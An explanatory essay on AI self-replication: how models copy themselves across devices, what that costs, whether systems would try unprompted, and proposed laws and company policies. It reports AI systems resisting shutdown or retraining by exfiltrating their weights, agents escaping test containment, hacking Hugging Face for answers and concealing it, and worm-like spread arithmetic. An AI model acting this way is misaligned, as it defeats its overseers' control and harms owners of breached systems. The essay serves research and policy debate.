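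Another objection is that large models are too bulky to move without someone noticing, a point that Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* attributes to experts who consider human criminals the nearer threat. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, or about a gigabyte per billion parameters. On a connection of 100 megabits a second:

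- A model with 9 billion parameters takes 12 minutes to send.
- The 119-gigabyte Qwen model takes 2.6 hours.
- A model with 5 trillion parameters, roughly what Nolan says some of the largest may have, takes four and a half days.

The difficulty of copying large models therefore protects people mainly from the strongest models. This protection weakens each year because small models keep gaining abilities that only large ones had before.

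*Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that an agent might not need to move a model to copy itself. It could copy just a small bundle of instructions and memories, and run on a model hosted elsewhere. An agent like this could spread in seconds, but a company that hosted the model could cut it off.

Critics also point out that nobody has seen an AI spread this way outside a test. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, security expert O'Reilly says that malware has copied itself for decades but that he knows of no case in the wild with a locally run language model. Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) that AI agents had already broken into other systems and out of their own, but still called full escape hypothetical. No case has become public since.

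The absence of such cases is real evidence, because open-weight models that can copy themselves onto weak targets have been available for months and criminals would have uses for them. Perhaps criminals get better results from ordinary malware, which is smaller, faster and more predictable.

But low success rates would not guarantee that this lasts. Growth depends on how many working copies each copy makes before someone deletes it. Air and colleagues found that one replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. An agent that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts. If only 1 in 200 succeeded, it would make 1.2 working copies on average, just enough for the number of copies to grow.

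That calculation assumes the agent never runs out of targets, which is probably false today. Few servers on the internet have the specialised chips these models need, and Air and colleagues think, but didn't test, that finding vulnerable ones is the main bottleneck. There are so many household devices that they would remove part of this bottleneck, so Zhou and Freeman's forecast would be important if it came true. At one doubling every three days, the number of infected devices would grow from one to two million in about nine weeks if nobody interfered.

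### Whether AI systems would try

All these experiments measure ability, which doesn't imply tendency. Air and colleagues distinguish the two, using tendency to mean whether a system would try to copy itself if nobody told it to.

Evidence of tendency depends heavily on what the researchers asked for:

| What the researchers did | What the models did |
| --- | --- |
| Used prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed" | 11 of 32 models copied themselves |
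| Gave them access to a group of computers and put them under pressure at work | More than half of the models tried to replicate |
| Told them a newer model would replace them | Some of the leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere |
| Trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying the company would retrain it to obey harmful requests | It tried to remove its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, against 0.5 percent without the trigger |
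| Ran the UK AI Security Institute's tests without such triggers | No spontaneous attempts |

Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes the later Fudan study that produced the first result, and Air and colleagues summarise the others. A model that copies itself when told to avoid being killed is mostly following instructions. The experiment with Claude 3 Opus is harder to dismiss because nobody asked the model to escape, but it seemed to be resisting a particular kind of retraining, which is much more selective than an animal's urge to survive.

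Tests in which copying is merely convenient are more informative. In one from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an agent has to keep a service running while an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of it to save resources. One way the agent can do this is to copy itself. An agent that does so has put its task ahead of any limits on copying, which can be dangerous, but it may do nothing to preserve its copies once the task ends. The same would be true of an agent that stopped a rival agent to free up memory, or hid from a shutdown command until it had finished. Such behaviour supports instrumental convergence, but it doesn't show that the agent has survival as a goal of its own.

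By the UK institute's measure, AI systems' ability to self-replicate rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, with no sign of spontaneous attempts. Air and colleagues expect this to change because companies are training agents to pursue longer-term goals, and staying switched on is more useful to an agent with a year's work to do than to one that answers a question.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the quality of 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rate the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the danger but has serious flaws, not that the danger is improbable. They found only two studies of autonomous replication, with conflicting results, so they call that evidence "speculative". Their review came out in October 2026 but covers systems only up to mid-2025,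 before Opus 4.6 and the Toronto worm.

They also point out that responsible researchers may never get fully realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities. The most convincing way to test whether a self-replicating AI would spread across the internet is to release one. People who demand that proof before acting would have to wait until a disaster happened or someone reckless released one.

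Accidents provide some evidence without that problem. Besides the three hacking incidents it disclosed in July 2026, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. But an agent that breaks into a computer to finish an exercise has not tried to copy itself there and keep running.

But an AI's own tendency to spread may matter less than this debate suggests. In Palisade's chain of copies across four countries, each agent passed the original prompt on to its copy, so every copy was also instructed to spread. An agent that obeys this instruction counts as self-interested, even though a person wrote it. Kurtzer's complaint about explicit instructions is therefore a reason to doubt stories in which AI decides to escape, but it gives little reason to worry less about people who would write such a prompt on purpose.

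### Paying for computing

A copy needs electricity and a processor to keep running. The smaller Qwen models run on one chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, or roughly $9,000 to $17,500 a year. An agent has to earn that money, steal it or persuade somebody to provide it.

Stealing computing power is the best-tested option. The Toronto worm runs entirely on the machines it infects, so each new copy costs its maker nothing, and no AI company can cut it off. But a copy disappears when the computer's owner wipes the machine, and owners have good reason to do that once the worm slows down their work.

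Whether AI systems can earn money is much less certain. RepliBench found in 2025 that models could rent cloud computers but struggled with the identity checks that many providers require. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions a service that offered to run agents on machines that no person directly controlled. The service was probably a cryptocurrency scam, but a working version could appear within a year, according to the essay.

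If AI agents become able to do more valuable work, the chips they run on might also become more expensive to rent. Clark reports a calculation by Dwarkesh Patel that if one high-end chip could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the price in August 2026. A copy that earned an engineer's salary could then owe nearly all of it in rent. Copies that earned slightly less would go bankrupt, as agents did in the simulated market of arithmetic problems. Once agents pay for their own computers, competition for those computers could determine which agents survive, without anyone planning it.

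### Notes for the next generation

Even a large population of identical copies would not evolve, so the most interesting result in Anthropic's experiments may be a minor one, from small models that left notes for later copies of themselves. With these notes, the success rate at setting up a model on a new machine rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

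If one copy finds that a device crashes unless the model is loaded in smaller pieces, and writes this down, the next copy can read the note and avoid the crash. The second copy has then inherited a useful trait from its parent, although their weights are identical.

Such notes could meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They can differ, some help copies succeed more than others, and copies inherit them from their parents. Copies would also inherit wrong notes, until the lines that relied on them died out. If copies with good notes succeeded in 84 percent of attempts and copies without them in 45 percent, and both made the same number of attempts, those with good notes would leave 1.87 times as many descendants per generation. They would grow from 1 in 1,000 to half the population in about 11 generations.

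The experiment didn't demonstrate evolution, because a line of copies can improve its notes simply by learning, without competing with other lines. To demonstrate evolution, researchers would have to start many lines, let their notes differ, and see whether the better ones displaced the rest. Notes also change only what a model knows. To exceed the abilities its weights give it, a replicator would have to change those weights, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* still describes models that build and train their successors as a future possibility. Hintze's self-copying models did pass on changes, but the models were tiny.

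### Why displacement needs chips and power plants

Everything so far concerns competition for computers that people have already built. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company's advice to prepare for a world in which replicators "are here to stay". They could shut hospitals or empty bank accounts, and people might never fully get rid of them, but this damage would hardly affect forests.

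The largest network of hijacked devices that 华尔街见闻 mentions had about two million, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. An AI that took over a network of that size would have about as much computing power as 40 high-end data-centre chips. At the prices Air and colleagues give, anyone could rent all 40 for $100 to $160 an hour. Most of the hijacked devices would have been plugged in anyway. If each drew 5 watts, the network would use 10 megawatts, which a quarter of a square kilometre of solar panels could supply.

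A replicator that takes over computers doesn't make new ones, so its population can't exceed the number of machines that people make, and it shrinks when people stop making them. If people vanished but the electricity stayed on, and a fifth of the remaining computers failed every year, 11 percent would still work after ten years and about 0.1 percent after thirty. The electricity would actually fail much sooner, because power stations need fuel, repairs and staff.

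To outcompete living things for land and energy without human help, machines would have to make more machines. The equipment that prints the most advanced chips contains about 100,000 parts, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes it. Those parts come from other factories, which need their own machines, metals, chemicals and power. Robots do some of this work already, but nobody has shown a set of machines that can do all of it, or even a small part of it indefinitely. Patel expects robots to eventually take over much of the supply chain for computing. Clark says that by then the world would be "pretty deep into the singularity", a period when AI transforms technology extremely fast.

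People could also take the last step for AI agents, by building more data centres for those that earned enough to rent them. But people could stop building, and the machines would decline as their parts wore out. People lose that option only when the supply chain runs without them.

A self-sufficient supply chain would be much easier to notice than a computer worm in a television box. A chip factory takes years to build and needs roads, water and a lot of concrete, so people should have plenty of warning. Paid human workers would also do most of the construction.

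## What limits are proposed and whether they would hold

Copied files are easy to hide, unlike chip factories, so any limit on self-copying AI needs to be based on something an inspector can measure or a court can define. The main candidates are copies, energy, computing power and dangerous abilities.

### Permission to copy

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to keep central control over the copying of AI. The abstract of their paper, *Evolvable AI*, adds that regulators should treat variants of a model as genetic material and change selection pressures so that deception doesn't help a variant spread. In Europe, a laboratory needs official consent before it releases a genetically modified microbe. By analogy, a company would need consent before it released a modified agent that could copy itself.

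Rana and Singh think regulators should ask whether a system can "become a lineage" as well as how capable it is. Their "evolvability risk assessment" looks for five properties, and an ordinary commercial agent could have all of them:

| Property | How an airline's booking agent might have it |
| --- | --- |
| It can start new copies | More copies start when more customers call |
| Changes carry over to later copies | The copies share a memory |
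| Something produces variation | The agent rewrites its own instructions |
| Something selects among variants | The airline keeps the versions that customers rate highest |
| It can act on the outside world | It issues refunds |

An airline could run this agent for years without losing control of it, so a ban on everything with these properties would cover many harmless systems. Rana and Singh instead propose conditions for releasing agents. Agents could not obtain cloud computing by themselves or deploy themselves without supervision. They would have to run in a sealed environment, and each variant would carry a digital signature that its owner could revoke. Developers would also have to run shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions and record which prompts, memories and add-ons each version inherited. If one version began to evade shutdown, investigators could look up which others had inherited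 the same add-on.

Cloud companies could enforce the first condition fairly well because they already check who rents their computers, but an agent that breaks into a computer avoids this check. Signatures have a similar weakness, since they work only on machines that refuse to run unsigned software. Phone makers can enforce this on their phones, but someone running a model on a home computer can remove the restriction. The scheme would mostly restrain companies that intend to obey it, which is still useful because most agents belong to such companies.

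### Energy and land

Hossaini proposes a ban on machines that gather their own energy, which engineering bodies would write into a standard like the electrical safety code. He also proposes energy audits of digital systems to look for unexpected agency, a search of the internet for unusual flows of energy and information, and plans for containing an outbreak like those that health agencies make for epidemics.

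The ban would cover a solar-powered robot that built more robots. Read literally, it would also cover a harmless solar-powered satellite that steers itself. A narrower version could apply only to machines that both gather energy and make their own replacements.

Audits would work better on large thefts than on small ones. Somebody would notice a data centre that used twice its usual electricity, but a hijacked television box drawing an extra 5 watts would go unnoticed among the hundreds of watts a household uses. Internet providers might find the box more easily from the gigabytes it sent.

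Neither measure would stop a company from building a data centre on a meadow. A bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026 comes closer. It would halt construction of new data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. After that, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), new centres must not harm the environment, worsen climate change or raise consumers' electricity bills, and local communities must be able to reject them. These rules would apply even if the AI inside was under full human control. But companies could build on meadows abroad instead, and the loss would be just as great.

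### Caps, grades and lawsuits

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes capping computing power at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running it, roughly the capacity of 100,000 high-end chips. Because only a few companies can make such chips, governments could track the chips, and Aguirre suggests building in controls so that large groups of them would run only with a licence.

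A fixed cap on computing would become less effective as developers learned to do more with less. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a model that needs 10^27 operations today would need 10^25 in a little over four years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would affect more companies.

For systems below the caps, Aguirre would make the rules stricter the more autonomous, general and capable a system was. A system weak in all three would face almost no rules. Developers of stronger systems would have to give regulators evidence of safety, and a system strong in all three would need approval before training began. Its makers would also have to pay for any harm it did, even if they had been careful.

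Liability works best when the harm has an identifiable victim and whoever caused it can pay. At $13 million a life, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, an accident that killed a million people would cost $13 trillion, which no company could pay. Wild animals can't sue, but governments can sue on their behalf. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Exxon agreed in 1991 to pay $900 million for damage to natural resources. Such a payment can fund the restoration of a beach, but it can't bring back an extinct species.

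The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test it and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble lists self-replication among the risks to consider, but none of these provisions bans a model for being able to copy itself.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

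In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter law for the United States. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that Sanders's announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing.

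The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, this means a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only matched people "across a broad range of domains", and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so.

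The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors' summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

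The most disputed part of the bill is a list of six "precursor" traits, including a system's ability to automate AI research, hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people and modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, own, fund or use a system with even one of these traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, today's models can already automate research and hack into computers, so the bill would ban existing products because of what later ones might do.

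This objection is right about the bill's reach. A poker program that bluffs can deceive people, so a literal reading might ban it too. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but his statement doesn't narrow the list. Supporters can fairly reply that a ban on superintelligence would come too late if it applied only once superintelligence existed. Governments restrict enriched uranium for the same reason. But they can measure how enriched uranium is, while the bill sets no minimum level for deception.

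In November, Casar suggested a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Reason notes that the September bill uses the term once and never defines it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how hard a definition would be. The company sets a threshold at roughly double the usual rate of AI progress, if automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause. If models normally became 9 times better in a year, by some measure, doubling the rate would make them 81 times better, because progress compounds. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Congress would take longer than a company to fix an awkward definition, and prosecutors would have to use it in the meantime.

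Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress, though employees of several leading AI companies supported it. A less sweeping bill, Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would let companies deploy advanced systems only if they joined a federal testing programme, and would impose fines of at least $1 million a day on those that refused. A company earning tens of billions might decide to pay the minimum fine, which comes to $365 million a year.

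### What each rule would reach

Limits on computing power may overlook the systems that are best at spreading. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter for each token of text. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself across four countries in Palisade's demonstration, has 27 billion parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did an earlier generation of Qwen, the total would be

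6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 operations,

which is below the threshold of 10^25. The list of precursor traits would still cover Qwen, because it can hack into computers, but the pause probably would not.

The table shows whether each rule would apply to four possible threats, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it.

| Case | Control of copying | Ban on gathering energy | Pause at 10^25 operations | Data-centre moratorium |
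| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A worm that spreads a small model across television boxes | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| Solar-powered robots that build more robots | Yes | Yes | Only if they need a large model | No |
| A powerful new model that stays in an existing data centre | Not until someone copies it elsewhere | No | Yes | No |
| A new data centre on a meadow | No | No | No | Yes |

No single rule covers all four. Someone worried mainly about wild species should care most about the case in the last row, the only one already happening on a large scale.

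### Companies' own rules

Until governments act, limits depend largely on what AI companies promise to do. Anthropic's first safety policy, in September 2023, called for stronger safeguards if a model showed early signs of self-replication. According to the changelog in its current policy, Anthropic replaced this trigger in October 2024 with a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests and faster preparation, because it had concluded that self-replication at the levels it first considered did not need the stronger safeguards.

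A critical commentary, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, also pointed out that the old policy aimed both to contain models that might copy themselves out and to protect models from thieves, while the new one covered only security against theft. The two aims overlap, but measures that keep thieves out may be easy for a model to bypass from inside.

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. In May it narrowed its security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping its own models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. Its reason is that careless companies would set the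 pace if careful ones stopped.

The version in force since July 2026 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and AI systems that could carry out sabotage in important settings, but it has no trigger or checkpoint for self-replication. The sabotage threshold might cover a model that tried to escape from Anthropic, but a model wouldn't cross it just because it could copy itself.

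Other companies made similar changes. In April 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics, separate from the abilities that trigger safeguards. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, in 2024, had a threshold for AI that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself. The company dropped that threshold in its 2025 revision.

Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* describes safeguards as coming down "in near-perfect lockstep" with rising success rates. The dates only partly support this. Anthropic removed the automatic trigger seven months before it released the earliest model in Palisade's tests, so it was not reacting to those results. But it did not restore the trigger after its models improved, and by then the old argument about levels of ability had become much weaker.

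There is a reasonable case for dropping the trigger, because companies run their best models in guarded data centres, and a model's ability to install somebody else's software on a badly defended computer may be weak evidence that it could escape. A threshold based on escaping from the company's own systems would be more useful. Anthropic's board can change any threshold after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the policy went through five versions between February and July 2026.

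### Copies that nobody can recall

A rule on developers becomes mostly ineffective once they publish a model's weights. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. If regulators found that a new closed model could self-replicate and ordered its developer to withdraw it, they might have only three months before anyone could download a similar one. Raschka's figure comes from an index of general ability, so the gap for self-replication could be longer or shorter.

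The best time to act on an open-weight model is before its weights are released, because the developer can't take them back. A regulator could therefore require stricter tests for open-weight models than for closed ones. An American regulator could impose this on American companies, but not on Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi.

The Sanders–Casar bill would ban possessing forbidden models in order to cover existing copies, so a researcher with one on a laptop could be committing a crime. Courts could order large websites to remove these models and cloud companies not to run them, which would probably eliminate most copies in ordinary use. Removing the rest would be much harder. Between 2003 and 2008, record companies took legal action against about 35,000 Americans for sharing music, but people kept sharing it.

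Aguirre's limits on computing power would do little to prevent copying, because running one small model takes a tiny fraction of the computing he would allow. The signatures and shutdown controls that Rana and Singh want would also fail against someone who has a model's weights and is willing to remove these safeguards. The "absolute and complete" control over copying that Müller and colleagues demand therefore cannot be achieved for models that are already public.

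Anthropic's advice, after its experiments with household devices, was to harden computers and prepare for replicators that nobody can fully remove. This could work without any control over who has a copy. Take the agent that tries to spread once an hour for ten days and leaves 1.2 copies on average. Either of these changes would make its numbers shrink:

- If the victim found it after eight days instead of ten, it would make 192 attempts and leave 0.96 copies.
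- If better security cut its success rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 250, it would also leave 0.96 copies.

Governments can help by setting basic security rules for internet-connected devices. Since April 2024, for example, British law has banned the sale of devices that all come with the same default password. Such rules cost little and would be worth having even if no AI ever tried to spread, because ordinary malware uses the same weaknesses.

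However, hardening has to continue for as long as the replicators do, because any variant slightly better at hiding would leave more copies. Owners also rarely update old routers. And because hardening only protects computers from unwanted software, it wouldn't stop a person from deliberately running a million copies on their own computers, or protect land that somebody has legally bought for more computers.

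### The warning about mirror bacteria

Scientists have sometimes tried to stop a dangerous replicator before anyone could make it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating "mirror bacteria". Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one form of each. Natural proteins are made almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms.

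Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses that kill bacteria. Mirror bacteria might escape both. The scientists feared the bacteria could spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants, with few natural enemies. They thought making one was probably at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to make one without strong evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. Research on individual mirror molecules could continue, because these can't reproduce and may make long-lasting drugs.

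Some of those who signed had wanted to make mirror cells, and one of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, stopped her work towards them. Conferences in Paris and Manchester followed in 2025, and researchers there disagreed about where to stop. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that builds proteins, would be useful for making drugs but would also bring a mirror cell much closer. So far, researchers have held back largely by choice.

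The mirror bacteria example shows that scientists can agree not to make something because of what it might do to the biosphere, even without proof. But conditions were unusually favourable. Nobody was selling mirror bacteria, few laboratories could have made progress towards creating them, and most of the medical benefits could be had without making a whole cell. Language models already have more than a billion users, and companies earn a great deal from making them more autonomous. It is also harder to tell an AI agent from a tool than to tell a cell that can reproduce from a molecule that can't.

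Mirror bacteria are more like machines that could gather energy and build their own replacements without people. Neither exists yet. In 2000 the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, published guidelines saying that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Following that rule costs companies almost nothing today, but it would cost them far more once a factory that needed no workers could make money.

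## Why the choice is called political

Whether companies would keep to such a rule once it cost them money depends on their rivals, their shareholders and the law, so engineers alone can't make it hold. This is one reason people call the future of AI a political choice rather than a technical one. The phrase covers three separate claims:

- Engineering cannot settle which future is worth having.
- No developer can stop alone while its rivals continue.
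- A few companies are deciding for everyone.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, an AI executive may sincerely object to the race and still think executives are the right people to end it.

### What engineering cannot settle

Engineers can tell a town how much water a new data centre will use and how many newts live in the pond on the site, but those facts don't settle how many newts it is acceptable to lose for the data centre. Engineering also can't settle whether people should welcome conscious machines as successors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that fast progress in AI would bring many such decisions in quick succession, including who may take resources in space, and that some would be hard to reverse.

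People who regard the problem as mainly technical think this exaggerates the disagreement. In their view, almost everyone wants to stay alive and in charge, so the urgent job is to build AI that does what people intend and computers that nobody can break into. Lifts are an encouraging precedent. Passengers in 1850 had good reason to fear them, but engineers then introduced a brake that grips when the cable breaks, which made lifts safer without a political debate about the future of tall buildings.

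AI may even speed up this work. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's score and the score the strong model reached after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

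Britain's AI Security Institute said in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Methods for keeping AI obedient could, if they worked perfectly, remove most of the danger that Müller and colleagues fear. But the AI would still obey its owner, who might be a dictator or a company that wants a meadow's land.

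### Bridges, tomatoes and bombs

The political theorist Langdon Winner explained in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) how a design can settle who has power. His best-known example is the parkways of Long Island, New York, where the official Robert Moses built about 200 overpasses too low for buses. Winner, who relied on a biography of Moses, believed this was deliberate. The overpasses kept poorer people, many of them black, from reaching the public beach by bus, while people with cars could still drive there.

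The sociologist Bernward Joerges later objected that buses were already banned from the parkways, and that other roads led to the beach. If he is right, the bridges made little difference at the time. But a government can repeal a rule much faster than it can raise 200 bridges.

A design can also shift power without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine for harvesting tomatoes, and bred tougher tomatoes to withstand it, with no plan to harm small farmers. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. By Winner's figures, California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs had been lost by the end of the 1970s.

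Winner also thought that a few technologies require a certain kind of politics. An atomic bomb needs guards, secrecy and a strict chain of command, even in a democracy.

AI developers make choices like these all the time. Suppose a hospital buys an agent that draws up the nurses' shifts, and its timetable takes effect unless a manager in another building objects within ten minutes. The ward sister has lost power, though no rule took it from her. In a few years the ward may have no one left who can write a timetable. The developer could have made the agent wait for her signature instead, without changing anything else in the software.

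The way a company releases a model also distributes power. A company that keeps the weights can cut off any customer, but once it publishes them, no one can stop others, including criminals, from using the model. Strict limits would make AI more like the atomic bomb in Winner's example, with a few guarded sites, licensed staff and a lot of secrecy. People who want limits in order to protect self-government therefore have to explain who would oversee the people guarding the AI.

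### Why nobody wants to stop alone

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

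Anthropic had made a similar argument in *When AI builds itself* in June. It thought slowing down "would likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, but a pause by one company would mainly change which company was in front. Anthropic expected to slow or pause if other leading developers did the same and each could check on the others.

Sensible companies can end up in a race that none of them likes. Suppose there are five companies, and each one that races adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Each company values a world without a catastrophe at 100, and its own place in the market at another 10. The table shows what one company can expect.

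| | The other four race | The other four stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It races | 90% × 110 = 99 | 98% × 110 = 107.8 |
| It stops | 92% × 100 = 92 | 100% × 100 = 100 |

The company does better by racing, whatever the others do. But each of the five gets 99 if they all race and 100 if they all stop.

If a company in the example valued its place in the market at 2 instead of 10, racing alongside the others would be worth 91.8, and it should stop even if nobody else did. So when executives say that competition leaves them no choice, critics can answer that this partly reflects how much the executives want to win. The executives can reply that rivals would hire their staff and take their customers, so stopping alone wouldn't reduce the risk at all.

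An agreement would have to deter cheating. In the example, a company that secretly raced while the other four stopped would gain 7.8. If companies caught cheating lost access to new chips, and that loss amounted to 20, inspectors would have to catch only about 39 percent of cheats to make cheating not worthwhile. Imperfect inspection can therefore deter cheating, though one undetected cheat could still cause the catastrophe.

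Anthropic pointed out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that somebody would have to decide what starts and ends a pause. It mentioned a precedent, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. Anthropic added that such arrangements took decades to build. They can also collapse, as this one did in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of violating it.

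In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein (2026) supported Anthropic's warning but noted that the company never mentioned China. Goldstein, who writes on technology and security and was speaking for himself, thinks a global pause is impossible without China, and that China is interested in safeguards mainly as a way to blunt America's lead. Chinese officials could likewise suspect that an American proposal to freeze the race while America is ahead is mainly a way to keep that lead.

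Goldstein also argued that a pause would be unenforceable without control of the chip supply. By his figures, the total capacity of AI chips has grown by more than 300 percent a year since 2022. If companies stopped training for a year but kept buying chips at that rate, they would resume with at least four times the computing power and might soon make up the lost time. But one company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates chip manufacturing, so inspectors would know where to begin.

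### A slowdown that might be illegal

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the whole AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, had dissented two days earlier (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026).

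Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports their argument that the companies illegally agreed to hold back their products, which would reduce what subscribers get for their money. The subscribers' lawyer added that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between profit-making companies determined its safety.

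The plaintiffs object only to an agreement among competitors to slow down, not to a company that slows down by itself or to companies that ask Congress for rules or an exemption. But a company in the race has the least reason to slow down by itself. If the plaintiffs win, a joint slowdown will need the government's help.

That help looks unlikely for now. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" that would let companies discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw no need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, because they could collude (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation but said he would set up an AI task force.

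Companies sometimes pause training on their own. A week after the suit, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. This disproves the strongest version of the claim, that competition makes any pause impossible, although a company gives up much less by pausing to fix a known fault than by pausing with no end date.

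### A few companies deciding for everyone

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies politics and the internet, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. If every company slowed down equally, the leader would stay ahead, which gives Amodei an interest in a slowdown but doesn't make his argument wrong.

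Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the June report by saying that the best approach was to "socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what was coming, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*. Warning people is different from asking for their views, and residents would soon object if a planning officer only told them what was coming. But the report also asked for people outside the companies to take part.

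Most Americans want their government involved. In an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll published on October 8, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half felt as strongly about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

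The poll is good evidence that people are uneasy, but weak evidence of what they would give up. One interviewee, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried most that self-driving trucks would take his job. He might support limits on autonomy but has no obvious reason to care whether a model can do both chemistry and law. Most respondents also wanted the government to minimise environmental harm, though that doesn't mean they would pay more for AI to protect a marsh.

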